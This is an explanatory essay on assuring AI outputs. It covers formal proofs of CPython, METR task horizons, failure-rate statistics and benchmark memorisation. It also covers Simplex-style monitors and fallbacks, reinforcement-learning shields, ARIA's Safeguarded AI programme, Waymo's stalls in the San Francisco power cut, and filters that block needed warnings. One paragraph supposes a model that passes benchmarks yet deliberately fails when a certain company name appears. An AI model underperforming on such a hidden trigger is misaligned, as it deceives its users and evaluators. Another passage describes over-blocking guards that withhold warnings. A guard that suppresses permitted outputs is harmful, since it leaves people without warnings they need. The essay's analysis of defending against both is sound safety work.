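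An unfinished project can still be useful. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to copy functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, into Lean and prove properties of them. By November they had completed 4,071 functions, or 16% of the total. The work had already led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of these concerned crashes or memory corruption that ordinary Python code could cause. Lean checks the proofs, but a second agent decides whether to accept each function, so acceptance also relies on a model's judgment.

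Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent.

Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours, according to Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper and describes the saving as four orders of magnitude. But the 17 hours is elapsed time, and many agents may have shared the work, so the saving in total effort could be much smaller. This is also a single success on a famous problem, and we would need to know how many similar searches failed to estimate how often they work.

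### Success and task length

METR, which tests AI models, measures how often they complete tasks of different lengths, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. The tasks mostly involve software. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set of tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

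METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by ten in a year.

For many uses, a 50% success rate is too low. Assuming that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task gives a rough idea of the task lengths at which it is more reliable. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then complete a task of t hours with probability 2^(−t/27). This is a simplification, not METR's measured curve.

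| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% |
| 4 hours | 90% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 25% |
| 100 hours | 8% |

To complete 27-hour tasks 99% of the time, the model would need a horizon 69 times as long. That takes about six doublings, or 22 months if the trend continues.

### From past tasks to the next one

A system can complete every task in a test and still have a true failure rate above zero. If it fails on a fraction q of tasks, the chance that it completes n randomly chosen tasks without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is below 5% when q is more than about 3/n. So 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and 1,325 out of 1,325 with a rate of up to about 0.2%.

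This calculation assumes that the old and new tasks are independent random samples from the same population. For VeriContest, a new problem from a similar programming contest nearly meets that condition, but code for a payment system does not. Even the rest of the same benchmark may differ, and Lwin draws no conclusion about the 400 VeriSoftBench tasks outside the subset.

Completion rates on easy tasks can hide differences between models. Kan and colleagues gave 40 lemmas with short proofs to Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, and both proved all of them. On lemmas with proofs longer than about 50 lines, Kimi often used up all 30 retries, while Opus succeeded.

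### Public answers

Past tasks may also have been easier for the model because the answers were in its training data. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers. A proof recalled from training is still valid, but success on problems with published answers is weaker evidence of how well a model will do on unsolved ones.

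The original Iris proofs are public. Kan and colleagues removed them from the files and cut off the agent's internet access so it couldn't look them up, but it could still have remembered them. As evidence against memorisation, they note that Aria's proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases. This rules out simple copying, though a model could still remember the main idea and write it differently.

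Aria also proved all 72 lemmas in a test set with no existing Lean proofs, 90.3% of them on the first attempt. This is better evidence, but the corresponding Coq files were already public, and the Lean versions split the work into smaller lemmas. Vero's Lean proofs are also new, but 13 of its 43 repositories come from projects in other formal languages, where proofs may already exist.

### Changes to the model or its settings

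A measured completion rate applies to one model at one setting. Serbanuta and colleagues gave ten of their theorems to nine models at five levels of effort. The table shows results for four of the models at three of the levels.

| Model | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
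| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Vero, changing only the effort setting raised the number of repositories GPT-5.5 solved from 2 to 27. A system that completes nearly every task could therefore complete almost none after a developer lowers the setting to save money or a provider replaces the model. Developers need to measure the completion rate again after any such change.

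### A model that does not try

A model may also stop before it has used its budget. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalise a recent theorem from financial mathematics in Isabelle. Claude finished after three weeks and more than 100,000 lines. Most of Traytel's later prompts just encouraged it to keep going.

Lwin's framework automates that encouragement. If the agent stops without a verified proof and budget remains, the framework resumes the session with the latest errors and an instruction to continue. This helps when a model gives up early, but not when it keeps submitting useless attempts.

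An arbitrary model could complete every benchmark task and still fail deliberately in real use, for example whenever a certain company's name appears in the prompt. The success rate on tests without that name would not reflect these failures. To check whether a model failed deliberately or because the tasks were too hard, a developer could give the failed tasks to other models. If a weaker model completes them, difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the failures.

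## Systems for which producing nothing is a failure

A theorem prover can always stop when it runs out of tries, because the theorem stays unproved and nobody is worse off. But for some systems, producing nothing is unacceptable. A car that stops receiving commands at 20 m/s keeps moving, a power grid without a controller can drift out of balance, and a patient whose alarm stays silent may die.

Theorems about gates tend to assume that blocking an action is safe. Ray models a blocked action as having no external effect, which makes blocking a safe default, but acknowledges that this leaves out the delay a block causes. That delay was the whole problem for the agent whose cloud computing bill kept rising while it waited for approval.

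### Recoverable states

These systems need a different condition. Let R be a set of states, such as combinations of a car's position and speed, with two properties:

- Every state in R is acceptable.
- From every state in R, some available fallback action keeps the system in R, whatever its surroundings do.

Engineers call the states in R recoverable. At each check, the gate allows the model's action only if every state the action could lead to before the next check is in R. Otherwise, or if the model has not answered, the gate uses the fallback. A system that starts in R therefore stays in R, whichever model is used. A theorem prover is the special case where R contains every state and the fallback is to do nothing.

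Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The car is recoverable at speed v and distance d from the obstacle if d > v²/10. Each metre of braking reduces both d and v²/10 by 1, so a recoverable car that brakes stays recoverable until it stops.

If the gate checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the gate must brake when the obstacle is 42 metres away or less, whether or not the model has answered. If the checks fall at 45, 43 and 41 metres, the gate brakes at 41 and the car stops 1 metre short. If the gate waited for one more check, the car would start braking at 39 metres and hit the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s.

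This assumes constant speed between checks. If the model can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could be going 20.3 m/s by the next check, which raises the limit to about 43.2 metres. An arbitrary model may accelerate at the worst moment, so the gate must either allow for this or examine each command before passing it on.

A slow model makes the car less useful but no less safe. If the model takes 3 seconds to reply, the car travels 60 metres before the reply arrives. The model therefore has to start while the obstacle is more than 102 metres away, or the gate will brake first.

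The guarantee now depends on physical conditions as well as software. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 metres to stop, so a gate that waits until 42 metres to brake will cause a crash.

### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described Simplex, a general design for such systems. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

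| Part | In the car | Does it need a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | The model | No |
| Fallback controller | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Yes |
| Monitor | Measures speed and distance | Yes |
| Switching rule | Brake at 42 metres or less | Yes |

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that we can't verify and a slow one, BubbleSort, that we can. The fast program may only rearrange the list, so it can't add, remove or change any items. If it finishes before a timer runs out, a checker checks whether the list is in order, and the system releases the list if it is. If the fast program is late or wrong, BubbleSort sorts the list instead.

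This system is totally correct for any fast program, even one that never answers. It always releases a sorted list, and it takes at most the timer's limit plus the time to run the check and BubbleSort. The generate-and-check loop had no such guarantee because all its candidates came from the model. But the guarantee requires a verified program that can already do the whole task. We have one for sorting, where the model only adds speed, but we have none for the Riemann hypothesis.

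In a vehicle or aircraft, the fallback usually does only part of the task. It keeps the system safe but may not reach the destination. The gate also checks only for safety. Sha notes that it may be impossible to determine whether a control command is correct, but that executing it is safe if the resulting state stays within the region the fallback can handle. A model could therefore drive the car in circles without triggering the fallback.

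Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions where the simpler one can keep it stable. The untrusted part can also be a person. Sha describes a pump that lets a patient request painkillers after surgery and must prevent an overdose however often the patient presses the button. Refusing a dose protects the patient from an overdose but leaves the pain untreated, so producing nothing meets only one of the pump's two requirements.

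Finding R is usually the hard part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to turn R into a switching rule, which is to shrink R by the fastest rate at which the state can change multiplied by the time between checks. This is how 40 metres became 42. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* finds recoverable states with a function that works like an invariant. In the car example, v²/10 − d is such a function because it is negative for every recoverable state and braking never increases it.

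If R is too small, the gate takes over when it doesn't need to. Having more than one fallback can help. For example, a car that can brake or move into an empty lane can recover from more states than one that can only brake. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews designs that combine several fallbacks for this reason.

### Proving that the fallback acts in time

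Partial correctness is enough for the model but not for the fallback, because a braking program that loops forever is partially correct but never stops the car. The fallback has to be totally correct, and it has to meet a deadline, since braking a minute late doesn't prevent the crash. Blocking can't enforce a deadline, so someone has to prove that the fallback meets it.

This is feasible because the fallback is small and contains no language model. A braking program might read two sensors, do one calculation and set the brakes. If it has no unbounded loops, engineers can add up the longest time each step can take on a given processor. The switching rule should account for any delay, since at 20 m/s a fallback that takes 0.03 seconds to start braking adds 0.6 metres to the 42 metres.

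Sha says the proof must show that faults in the untrusted software can't corrupt the fallback, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works despite whatever hardware faults the designer has assumed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. The fallback and the monitor must run in every control cycle, so the guarantee no longer holds if an operating system crash stops them. As one remedy, Sha's group was working on putting the fallback on a separate programmable chip, where the operating system can't affect it.

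Avoiding an accident may not be enough if the system then takes too long to return to normal operation. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a way to design fallback controllers that also guarantee a timely return.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative school of thought that makes no assumptions about the fallback controller, which therefore doesn't have to be verified. The untrusted controller can propose its own emergency plan, for example "continue for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop", and the monitor checks the whole plan before the car starts it. If no new plan passes in time, the car finishes the last one that passed, so this form of generate-and-check always has a stored plan in reserve. The checker and the mechanism that carries out the stored plan still have to work on time,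 and the car needs an approved plan before it sets off.

### Shields for learned controllers

Simplex starts with a particular fallback and determines which states that fallback can handle. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start with the safety rule and calculate the largest possible R. They call the result a shield and use it to protect systems that learn by trial and error, including during training.

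The calculation treats control as a game against the environment. It starts with all the acceptable states and removes any state from which every available action might lead outside the remaining set, repeating this until no more states need removing. From the states that remain, the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, when the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Leaving the valve alone isn't safe, because the tank may eventually overflow if the valve is open or run dry if it's closed.

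The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 and no water flowed out, the tank could reach 100 litres before the valve could close again. The shield also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank within three seconds. Between these limits, the learner can do whatever saves the most energy, subject to the three-second rule.

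A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose and replace any unsafe action with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always has at least one safe action to offer, because the system can reach only states in R, and every state in R has a safe action by construction. They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if the surroundings could then force a violation. Their learner always picks an action, but a language model might not reply in time, so the gate would have to treat silence as an unsafe choice and substitute a safe action.

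All of this depends on a correct description of the surroundings. If water could flow into the tank at 3 litres per second, the limit of 93 would be too high. The construction counts any behaviour outside the description as a win for the controller, so the proof guarantees nothing once the surroundings behave in a way the description rules out. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that writes the description automatically for small simulated grid worlds. The computer already has the rules of those worlds, but nobody has a complete set of rules for a city street.

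### Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's programme

In 2024 David "davidad" Dalrymple and others proposed a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. These approaches combine a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. A designer also needs such a world model to calculate recoverable states.

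Dalrymple then led the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the aim as building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, and gives electricity grids and clinical trials as examples.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current programme thesis (May 2026), describes automated systems made up of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller to fall back on, all certified as a whole. This is the Simplex design with a guarantee that may be probabilistic. The plan also includes monitoring that compares incoming observations with the world model, which could reveal when the model's assumptions no longer hold.

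One kind of specification in the thesis limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. With this comparison, the designer can't assume that inaction is harmless, but the limit can be too lenient. If a grid would black out without its controller, a controller that allows the same blackout adds no harm by this measure, so the specification also needs an absolute limit on the probability of harm.

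The programme has moved away from the applications where fallbacks matter most. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes, though first-round projects will run to completion. It now concentrates on verification tools and cybersecurity, and ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to the verification tools. Ammann says the programme changed because AI progressed faster than expected and international agreement on a gatekeeper became less likely. Physical systems remain a later goal, but the £59 million programme ends in late 2027.

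Its cybersecurity call was still open in autumn 2026, with a cut-off on October 31. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a security product, which AI will verify and another team will attack.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to cross. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) says the cars wait until someone answers. This waiting loop has no time limit and no fallback other than standing still.

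Staff normally answer promptly, but at about 5 PM requests began to rise well above their usual level, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections while they waited for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. The 829 cars that operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these involved dark signals, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself.

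The stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a San Francisco County Transportation Authority report on a hearing in March, describes an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. The report also gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

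Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waiting may also have been the right choice for each car considered alone, because it avoided a dangerous crossing. But whether a stopped car is acceptable depends on what is behind it and how many others have stopped. If the specification includes "does not block an ambulance", a car standing in an intersection isn't in a recoverable state unless it can reliably get out of the way.

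The cars also shared a limited number of remote staff, and the power cut made many cars request help at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces the waiting but relies more on each car's own decisions. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, which is a better fallback than stopping in the road. A car could do this automatically after a fixed wait, if it can find a safe place to park without remote help.

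Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that after an earthquake, hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews.

### Warnings that never get out

Blocking text can also cause harm. Amer and colleagues argue that when a sound guard blocks permitted outputs, it may block warnings and remedies. They suggest that a research tool might withhold the idea that leads to a treatment, or a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar way of finding a vulnerability, but they don't report that any filter has done this. Users can't easily find out whether one has, because they can know that a filter exists without knowing what it removed.

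They connect this to their theorem about forced refusals. Suppose a guard must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted output whose absence could cause harm. If any permitted output could be one of these, the guard must pass all permitted outputs while blocking all forbidden ones, which is impossible when no algorithm can decide the policy.

This requirement is very demanding, as they acknowledge. Several outputs may meet the same need, so it may be enough for one to get through, and that one need not come from the model. Suppose a model reads a patient's measurements and writes alerts, and a gate blocks an alert because the alert misquotes one reading. An ordinary hospital alarm that sounds whenever the patient's oxygen falls below a fixed level would still protect the patient from that danger. The model can add warnings but can't silence the alarm. The alarm is a verified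 fallback in Sha's sense, and it has to work on time for the same reason the brakes do.

A person can also be the fallback, but Amer and colleagues write that an overseer needs enough information, time and authority to question or refuse what a system does. Waymo's remote staff ran out of time, and they were only answering whether a car could cross.

If the model finds a danger that nobody else would have thought of and the gate blocks its report, neither a person nor a simple alarm can supply the missing warning. People are then no worse off than they would have been without the model, unless they have stopped looking for such dangers because they expect the model to find them. Similarly, a hospital that removes its old alarms after installing a better system puts patients at risk when the new system fails to warn of a danger. Amer and colleagues recommend giving people a way to contest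 refused outputs. For warnings, this could mean sending the blocked text to a specialist, clearly marked as unchecked. That would be a deliberate exception to the rule that nothing unchecked gets out, so the specialist would have to verify the warning before anyone acted on it.
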